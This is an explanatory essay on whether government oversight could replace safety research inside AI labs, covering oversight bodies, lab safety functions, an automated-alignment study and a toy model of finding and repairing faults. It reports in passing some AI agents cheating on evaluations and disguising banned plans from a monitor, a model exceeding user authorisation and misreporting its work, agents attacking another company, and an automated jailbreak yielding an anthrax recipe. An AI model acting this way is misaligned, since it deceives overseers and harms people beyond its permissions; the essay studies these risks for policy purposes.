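# Can government oversight replace safety research inside AI labs?

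## What replacing lab safety research would mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer without a person prompting each one. People in the field use the word "labs" for the companies that train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States and Z.ai and DeepSeek in China.

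Labs also do most of the work of finding and fixing dangerous behaviour in their own models. Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. So the companies that profit from a model are also the main source of knowledge about its dangers. This raises the question of whether a government could do this work instead, with laws that force labs to disclose what they know and officials who can inspect them.

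Safety research means finding out how a model could cause serious harm and developing ways to prevent it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A mitigation is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that makes a known harm less likely.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, evaluates AI models but relies on the companies that make them to fix the problems it finds. In 2026, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, four of its experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute sends its findings to the company, whose engineers "try to fix it, report something back to us", according to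 team leader Xander Davies. The institute could hardly make the fix itself, since it does not own the model and gets no information about how labs train the leading models.

Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way, so the examiner has to check every step. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so moving safety research out of the labs would mean moving work whose methods are still being developed.

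Oversight means outside examination by a public body or by a private one acting under public authority. Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on labs to publish or report specified information about their models and safety practices. American states have begun to pass such laws, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Associated Press contrasted AI with cars, for which the US road safety agency runs crash tests with dummies, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The comparison is useful partly because the agency leaves brake design to engineers employed by the carmakers.

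### Three meanings of "replace"

"Replace" can mean at least three things here, so people who disagree about whether oversight could replace lab safety research may be talking about different things.

One is a handover. Labs stop doing safety research and government does it: public employees look for dangerous behaviour, work out why it arises and develop the remedy. This takes a government with the people and the computing power, and with access to models deep enough to change them and not just question them. It also takes some way of making a lab apply a remedy that its own staff had no part in. (If a state took over the training of frontier models altogether, safety research would presumably move with it. But that is a different proposal, since it leaves no labs to oversee.)

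Replacement could also mean outside checking. Labs continue their research, but an examiner repeats their tests or runs different ones, and the public relies on the examiner's findings instead of the labs'. This replaces only a lab's role as sole judge of its own model. Outside checking can be mild, with examiners who come by invitation and give advice, or strict, with examiners who can block a release.

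The third meaning is redundancy. Labs have to disclose what they know and let inspectors in, and these duties make in-house research unnecessary, so nobody takes it over. But a disclosure law only moves information and does not, by itself, create any. If nobody at a lab has studied whether its model behaves differently when it is being tested, the lab has nothing to disclose about this, and an inspector will find nothing about it in the lab's files. The inspector could do the missing study, but then the research would have been handed over to government rather than made redundant.

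Oversight might still make lab safety research redundant if exposure and the threat of penalties pushed labs to build safer models from the start, which would leave fewer dangers to find. But this works only if labs already know how to build a safe model and merely lack the will, because otherwise someone still has to work out how.

It matters which meaning is in play, because the same piece of evidence can settle one and barely touch another:

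- That labs have commercial reasons to go easy on themselves is a good argument for outside checking. Taken alone it gets no further, since a biased researcher may still be the only one able to do the research.
- That government testers can break a lab's safeguards also supports outside checking. A handover needs evidence that government staff can develop the repairs as well.
- A shortage of public money, staff or computing power would come close to sinking a handover. For outside checking it mostly limits how many models examiners can test, and how thoroughly.
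- For redundancy, evidence about disclosure laws would have to show outsiders using disclosed facts to find dangers that nobody inside had looked for. Catching a lab that left out an awkward result is a different achievement, and one that outside checking already promises.
- If an oversight body bends towards the companies it examines, or towards the politicians above it, outside checking loses one layer and the labs' own research remains. After a handover there is no other layer.

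Drug regulation is a precedent for outside checking, and if anything it counts against handing safety research over to government. Hatheway wrote that the public does not rely on companies to evaluate their own risks in other high-stakes industries, and gave medicines as her example. But as she describes it, drug companies still conduct the clinical trials, within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration.

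### Three government bodies and what they can compel

UK AISI tests frontier models for the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It works with Britain's national security agencies on the threats it identifies. It has no regulatory power, so it needs a lab's consent to see anything the lab has not released.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates American and foreign models for national security risks. It cannot compel a lab to do anything. Its remit consists of voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and a role as industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

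The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act gives the Commission the legal power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine providers.

CAISSI's name keeps changing. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates the announcement to 3 June 2025.

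The centre's latest change of name seems to follow from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST had retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (first published in 2017) by 30 September, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* uses the centre's new name on 12 October. The centre was therefore almost certainly renamed between the order and that report, though the exact day is unclear. The new name does not narrow the centre's subject, because the order's "super intelligence" includes everything that the existing legal definition of AI covers, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

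### From Bletchley to late 2026

In July and September 2023 President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year, and in November he announced the British institute, UK AISI, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Several other countries, including Japan, France, India and China, have since formed similar institutes. The EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. Trump, by contrast, revoked Biden's AI directives in January 2025, in his first week back in office, and that December he issued an order to combat state-level AI regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos, from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside America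 to get access for testing. In May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and in June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before release. Alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control followed, and on 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. By 8 November CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. NIST has, however, issued guidance from CAISSI on responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

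### Who argues for what

The politicians, executives and critics discussed below disagree about who should check the labs and whether a lab may refuse. None of them argues that labs should stop doing safety research or that disclosure would make it unnecessary.

In the best-known line on this question, Sunak told the New York Times that companies cannot "mark their own homework" and that the marking "is the job of democratic institutions". His metaphor implies that companies would still do the safety research, as a pupil still does the homework a teacher marks, though the line can sound like a call for government to take it over. The institute he created works this way too, finding weaknesses and leaving the company to fix them.

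Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, goes further than Sunak. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing resources and funding kept apart from commercial pressure, which would test systems before and after deployment and publish their methods and results. The institutes would also replicate companies' safety claims, so companies would still have to make them. She is also doubtful about having the government do the checking. She was writing in May 2026, when the White House was considering having intelligence officials review new models, with industry executives helping to design the process. She thought this was no better than leaving the decision to a few chief executives. Whether an examiner is independent of the labs is therefore a separate question from whether it is part of the government.

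The US administration takes the opposite position. On the day of the Accord, the vice president advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". This approach still includes some outside checking, since the signatories promised to use an independent external auditor. But the promise is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The administration's position has also shifted. Crowell & Moring's lawyers read the Accord as a turn away from the June order, which had at least intended to have government examiners look at new models.

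Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have both promoted independent evaluation firms as a way to vet their companies' safety practices, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money and support. This support is more than show, but a lab can currently limit what the firms see or forgo their evaluations altogether. That is a serious limitation if the purpose is to stop relying on the lab's word. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a further problem. If the largest companies set up internal evaluation systems and also hire external evaluators, he asked, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?"

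## What safety research inside AI labs does

Safety research at a lab has five functions: discovering failures, measuring them, inventing mitigations, building those mitigations into training, and monitoring models in use. Outsiders already do some of this work with ordinary access to a model. Other parts need things only the lab has, so whether government could take over the work depends on the function.

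### The five functions

Discovering a failure means finding harmful behaviour that nobody has yet described. Labs do this partly by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. In March 2026 researchers introduced "abstractive red-teaming" on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The method searches for categories of user question that reliably make a model depart from the character its developers intended. Finding a category is more useful than finding one bad answer because the lab can then expect similar failures on questions nobody has tried. The British experts who extracted an anthrax recipe from a chatbot also discovered a failure, but they worked outside the lab.

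Researchers measure a model's failures so that they can tell whether a later change to the model helped. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MASK is a public benchmark for deception, and HarmBench is one for jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies. For failures that appear only over a longer exchange, researchers can use Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model in simulated adversarial conversations.

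Inventing a mitigation means having an idea for changing the model, trying it and comparing the results. One well-known idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful. Lately AI agents have done some of this work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

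Building a mitigation into training means making it work in the full-sized model, alongside everything else the lab wants from that model. This is difficult because a repair for one failure can make another worse, or make the model refuse harmless requests. Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4.8 through extensive alignment training before release, on top of an initial round of supervised training. (Alignment training is training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.)

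Monitoring continues after release. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI posted about Control Room on its *Safety* news page, describing it as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A month earlier, the company reported disrupting "false front" operations that used AI. Monitoring can have large gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) noted that Clio, Anthropic's tool for auditing conversations while protecting privacy, covered people using the company's own app but not businesses that connected to the model through their own software.

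The five functions differ in the access they need. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download them.

| Function | Access it needs | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering failures | The model; also training records, if the failure starts in training | Yes for a public model |
| Measuring failures | The model and a benchmark | Yes for a public model |
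| Inventing mitigations | A model whose weights the researcher can change | Yes on open-weight models, though the result may not carry over to a frontier model |
| Building mitigations into training | The training run | Not without working inside the lab or taking over the model |
| Monitoring models in use | Logs of live use, including the lab's own | Only with the lab's logs |

Outsiders can get the access they lack if the lab consents or, in part, through legal powers such as those in the EU's AI Act. But the power to demand documents and test a model does not include the power to retrain it.

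### One failure, from discovery to repair

Sycophancy is a good example because researchers have taken it through most of these functions. A sycophantic model abandons a correct answer when the user states a mistaken belief. Researchers had described the problem by 2023, and several public benchmarks now measure it. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a repair from research done by AI agents.

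The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Then five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model. Each of the five repeated the same loop:

1. The agent read the survey and the results so far, and chose a method.
2. It wrote the method up as a short paper before seeing any result, which ruled out inventing a justification afterwards.
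3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went up on a forum where the other agents could build on it.

The loop ran for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

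closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, so a model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. This mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others.

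For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used a published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents refined this technique by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote those answers, which steered it away from sycophantic patterns and produced cleaner training examples. The best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement held on a larger model.

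When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the full version closed only 23% to 29% of the sycophancy gap. They also had agents look for more novel methods. The winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in Petri's simulated conversations, so a better benchmark score does not guarantee better behaviour.

This work used a model that anyone can download, so an outsider could have developed the repair. But an outsider could not have applied it to a closed frontier model, because adjusting a model's internal activity requires its weights.

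### What the automated researchers could and could not do

Sycophancy was one of ten failures in the study. The others were:

- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, where a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in the data it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, where a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
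- concealing uncertainty

Anthropic reports that the agents found improvements on all ten and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study excluded any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a proposal, which Chen's team then implemented and scored. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

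The comparison favors the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. The agents could try a method, see its score and try again, roughly 150 times per failure, while the humans had one attempt and no feedback. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the method works. For deception, the size of the agents' lead depends on whether average or best results are compared. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so one person's untested idea came fairly close.

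Thirty runs in which the agents started from the researchers' proposals did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same human-written literature, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas are useless. It does suggest that once there are good benchmarks for a failure, trying many methods matters more than having an expert pick the first one.

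That is relevant to a handover, where a shortage of expert staff is an obvious obstacle. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and a single training attempt needs one processor for half an hour. A government with few safety researchers could probably do this kind of inventing now. (It would be using a lab's model to do it, though, which limits how independent of the labs it could claim to be.)

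In a further experiment on a frontier model, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5, the weaker model, had to repair all ten failures together by creating training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is an impressive result, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only those ten failures. Only Anthropic could have run or allowed the experiment, because nobody else has the early version of Opus 4.8.

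Some agents also cheated. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Others had copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. However, the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic warned may not work on future models.

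Chen and colleagues list further limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. The study did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers at frontier labs, who have more time and resources, might have produced better ideas than the 28 in the study. The agents also could not work on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the study barely addresses the work of discovering failures.

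Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when AI agents do alignment research that has no clear score, their work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a lab confident in a model that it has failed to align. This could happen even without sabotage by the agents, because the research involves judgements that are hard to check. A government that used automated researchers would face the same problem, and would find the errors harder to spot because it would know less about the model.

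### How much of the research comes from labs

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Companies produced 383 of these, about a third, and universities produced 795. The companies' work had more influence than their share of the papers would indicate, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

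A third is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the sample leaves out every other university and all the independent research groups. A broader count covers the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. The yearly share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although one of the three 2026 conferences has yet to take place. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the safety papers, since some may have authors from more than one of these labs.

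Labs publish a lot of their safety research on their own websites without submitting it to a conference. A January 2026 count covered 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, using a language model to classify which were about safety from their titles. The share about safety seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The fall may not be real, because the count missed a separate Anthropic site that carries much of the company's alignment research.

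Any count of publications also misses the research that labs don't publish. Delaney and colleagues, who sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic, gave several reasons why a lab might not publish. Details of a safeguard can help people who want to defeat it. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors or foreign governments. And sometimes nobody wants to take the trouble to write a paper. The training that brought the released Opus 4.8 to its 72% score is practical safety work, but a count of papers won't include it unless somebody writes it up.

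A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. A minor variation on an old benchmark counts as much as a technique that every lab adopts. Citation totals correct for this a little, but they depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to lack one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, while all of the company's generative AI research in the data had 17,709 in total.

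Staff numbers are hardly more certain. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public material for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic may be right, since safety work there is spread across teams, but outsiders can't check the number.

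AI labs publish a minority of safety papers, but public evidence is not enough to determine how much of the research they do. Their advantage is greatest in research on their own unreleased models, which outsiders can't do without the labs' cooperation.

### Does commercial interest shape the research?

If labs choose research topics to suit their business, some dangers will go unstudied however good the researchers are. Strauss and colleagues think this is happening. They searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found them in only 4% of the companies' papers. Universities published only a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but they published 53 on medical uses against the companies' 9, and 53 on misinformation against 8. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots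 or relationships with them.

These figures are weaker evidence of commercial bias than they first appear. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet the same subjects came up in only 6% of their papers. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the neglect to a concern with existential risk, which directs attention to what a future model might do on its own and away from the effects of current products. That priority could be mistaken without being commercially motivated. The search was also crude, because it would have missed any paper on persuasion that didn't use one of the chosen words in its title or abstract.

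Labs' control over information is a more serious problem. A company holds the logs of how people use its models and the reports of what went wrong, and it has little reason to share material that could support a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues report that when academics get access through a partnership, the company typically has to approve what they publish. They also report signs that Google DeepMind has deliberately published less to protect its competitive position.

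Safety researchers have also become less separate from the people who build products. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026. Such a merger can make sense, because a safety team that joins at the end of development arrives after most decisions have been made. The drawback is losing a separate team that can act as a counterweight when safety conflicts with the wish to release a product, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

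Contact with outsiders can be risky for the researchers too. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for an investigation by METR, an outside organisation, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who read Korbak's account may well become more careful about what they tell an examiner.

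Medicine has much better evidence on what happens when a company studies its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The data on harms were too limited to show a difference.

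Cochrane found that the sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who was getting which treatment. The bias must have come in somewhere that the checks don't cover, possibly through control over the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor.

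If AI resembles medicine here, an official can't rule out bias in a lab's safety report just by checking that the methods are sound. The official would also need to run independent tests, or at least see the tests that the lab left out. But drug trials are similar enough for reviewers to compare thousands of them, whereas AI evaluations vary between labs and often between models. Researchers therefore can't use the size of the bias in medicine to estimate its size in AI.

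The study of automated researchers is a small example of how presentation can vary. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later paper dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". Anthropic's summary describes the winning solution for Opus 4.8 as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than the company's own procedure. The paper makes a more modest comparison with other developers' published methods, which used a hundred to a thousand times more data. None of this is improper, and the revisions made the paper more cautious, but someone who read only the summary would be more impressed than someone who read the paper.

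### When a lab has its own reasons to be careful

Labs can argue that they also lose when a model fails, because customers leave and regulators take notice. Delaney and colleagues identified three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: protecting its reputation, complying with regulation, and making its models more useful. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that companies also behave better partly because they fear employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys" and leave.

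The publication figures give this reply some support. Strauss and colleagues found 24 company papers and 28 university papers on hallucinations and coding errors, even though universities published far more overall in the sample. Paying customers notice these failures quickly, so companies have good reason to study them.

A company has less commercial motive to fix harmful behaviour that its customers like. A chatbot that flatters its users or keeps them talking late into the night may be good for business. Strauss and colleagues give the example of Character.ai, which faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Meta later loosened its own rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots, so fear of lawsuits evidently had not deterred the whole industry.

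A lab's commercial incentive to prevent harm also weakens when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or when nobody can trace it to a particular model. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, which could be a small part of the damage in a very large disaster. A lab that postpones a release to study an unlikely catastrophe pays for the whole delay, while its competitors and the public share the benefit.

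In 2024 Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which research such incentives would hold back. They named three topics that companies had published little on and would probably keep neglecting: harm from interactions between AI systems, small deliberate demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and systems designed to be safe from the start. They thought progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. The prediction has held up only in part. By 2026 Anthropic had published a study of teams of AI agents, which found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. By then labs were selling agents that work together, so the topic had become part of their business.

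## The argument for replacement, step by step

If labs neglect dangers that are unprofitable to study, one response is to give all safety research to people with no product to sell. The strongest argument for this has five premises. In the argument, a "fault" is any harmful behaviour in a model or any weakness that lets someone misuse the model.

1. Commercial interest biases the research that labs do on their own models. (This is true if labs search less hard for a fault, or report it less fully, when finding it would cost them money.)
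2. A government body would be less biased. (This is true if neither its budget nor its leaders' careers depend on how well the labs do.)
3. Disclosure and inspection would give this body what the labs know. (This is true if labs keep honest records and examiners can both obtain and understand them.)
4. The body could also find out what the labs don't know. (This is true if its staff can run tests that the labs haven't thought of, or have avoided, on the models that matter.)
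5. Once the body knows of a fault, it can get the fault repaired.

The conclusion is that society can do without safety research inside the labs.

Parts of this argument have serious defenders. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". It attributes the problem to incentives rather than bad researchers, since a company that wants to launch a model will tend to design tests that confirm it is ready. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, count public bodies among the most independent auditors and recommend that they take part directly in the most safety-critical tests. But both works argue for outside checking, and Stein and colleagues expect labs to keep helping to collect the evidence.

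The first four premises are about knowledge. Even if they are true, and a government knows everything about a model's faults that anyone could know, the model is as dangerous as it was before. So the argument depends on the fifth premise, about repair, which may look like the least controversial.

### Who does the repairing?

"Get the fault repaired" doesn't specify who does the repair. If the lab's safety researchers do it, the conclusion is false, because society still needs them. If government staff do it, they need the means to retrain somebody else's model. The argument works best if the remedy already exists and the lab's ordinary engineers only have to apply it. Some faults are like this, and the strength of the argument depends on how many.

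The best evidence for the premise comes from July 2025, when the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought the product's other protections would keep attackers from exploiting them, but then they combined the flaws with another attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

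No law compelled OpenAI to do this, and it still acted very quickly. But the attack relied partly on weaknesses in conventional software, which engineers have decades of experience patching. A company without safety researchers might have patched those weaknesses too.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI in the same year required more from the company. Starting in May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI dealt with some of the vulnerabilities by changing the product's engineering or how it enforced its rules, but others required further training of its classifiers,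 the models that sort dangerous content from harmless. The institute then attacked the strengthened safeguards, and the two teams met about once a week through the summer.

OpenAI reported that, in the view of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an attack that beat the whole system by the end took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it. NIST and UK AISI both referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so the public evidence about the repairs comes mainly from the companies that made them. Even so, the order of events shows that each round of testing was useful because OpenAI had people who could turn the last round's findings into a better safeguard.

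Other faults come from the way a lab trained the model, and no patch will remove them. OpenAI attributed the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to changes ranging from the data in pre-training (when a model first learns from a huge body of text) to the grading in reinforcement learning (when it later attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts). A regulator can order a company to make its model less deceptive, but somebody still has to find out by experiment which data to change and how to grade an honest answer.

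Sometimes the lab can't find out in time how to fix a model either. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed the model going beyond what users had authorised and misreporting what it had done. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Here the trade-off was with "laziness", a model's tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it didn't do unsafe or unauthorised things. OpenAI knew about the fault, had a launch at stake and employed many of the people best placed to repair it. A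 legal duty to repair the fault would have put more pressure on OpenAI but would not have given it a way to do so.

A defender of replacement could answer that AI agents will soon supply the method to anyone who asks. This is a good answer for well-understood failures. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger open-weight models, one with 72 billion weights, and the agents reduced all ten failures in the study together.

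But Chen and colleagues also found that agents working against only one benchmark didn't produce a repair that carried over to other tests. This is a problem for any regulator who certifies a repair by rerunning the test that exposed the fault. A lab that has dismissed its researchers could train the model until it passes that test and leave the underlying fault in place, perhaps without knowing it.

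### Substitutes and complements

In economics, two things are substitutes if having more of one makes an extra unit of the other less valuable, and complements if it makes that extra unit more valuable. A second smoke alarm in the same kitchen is a substitute for the first, since it helps only if the first fails. A fire extinguisher is a complement to the alarm, because an early warning is worth more to someone who can put the fire out.

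People who write about AI auditing usually call it a complement to the labs' own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with deep access to confidential information should check the labs. It says that auditing complements internal safety practices and regulation and "doesn't replace them". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes audits by a company's own staff as complementing external evaluations. Both papers use the word in its everyday sense, for two things that go well together. In the economists' sense, an outside examiner is a substitute for the lab in finding faults but a complement to it in getting them repaired.

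### A hundred faults

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has 100 serious faults. The lab finds 80% of them and an outside examiner finds 50%. The two search independently, so the examiner is as likely to find a fault the lab missed as one the lab found. With in-house safety research, the lab can repair 90% of the faults that either of them finds, but without it, the lab's engineers have only existing remedies and can repair just 30%.

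If L is the share the lab finds, E the share the examiner finds and r the share of found faults that the lab repairs, then:

share found = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − E)

unrepaired faults = 100 × (1 − r × share found)

| Arrangement | Found | Repaired | Unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | 80 | 72 | 28 |
| Lab and independent examiner | 90 | 81 | 19 |
| Examiner alone, no in-house research | 50 | 15 | 85 |
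| Lab, and examiner who repeats its tests | 80 | 72 | 28 |
| Lab that relaxes and finds 60%, and examiner | 80 | 72 | 28 |

Adding the examiner to the lab's research cuts the number of unrepaired faults from 28 to 19, but replacing the research with the examiner triples it.

In every version of the example the examiner finds 50 faults, but only 10 of them are new when the lab has already found 80. A better lab leaves fewer new faults for the examiner to find, so the two are substitutes in searching. The value of those 10 findings depends on repair, and they lead to nine repairs with in-house research but three without it.

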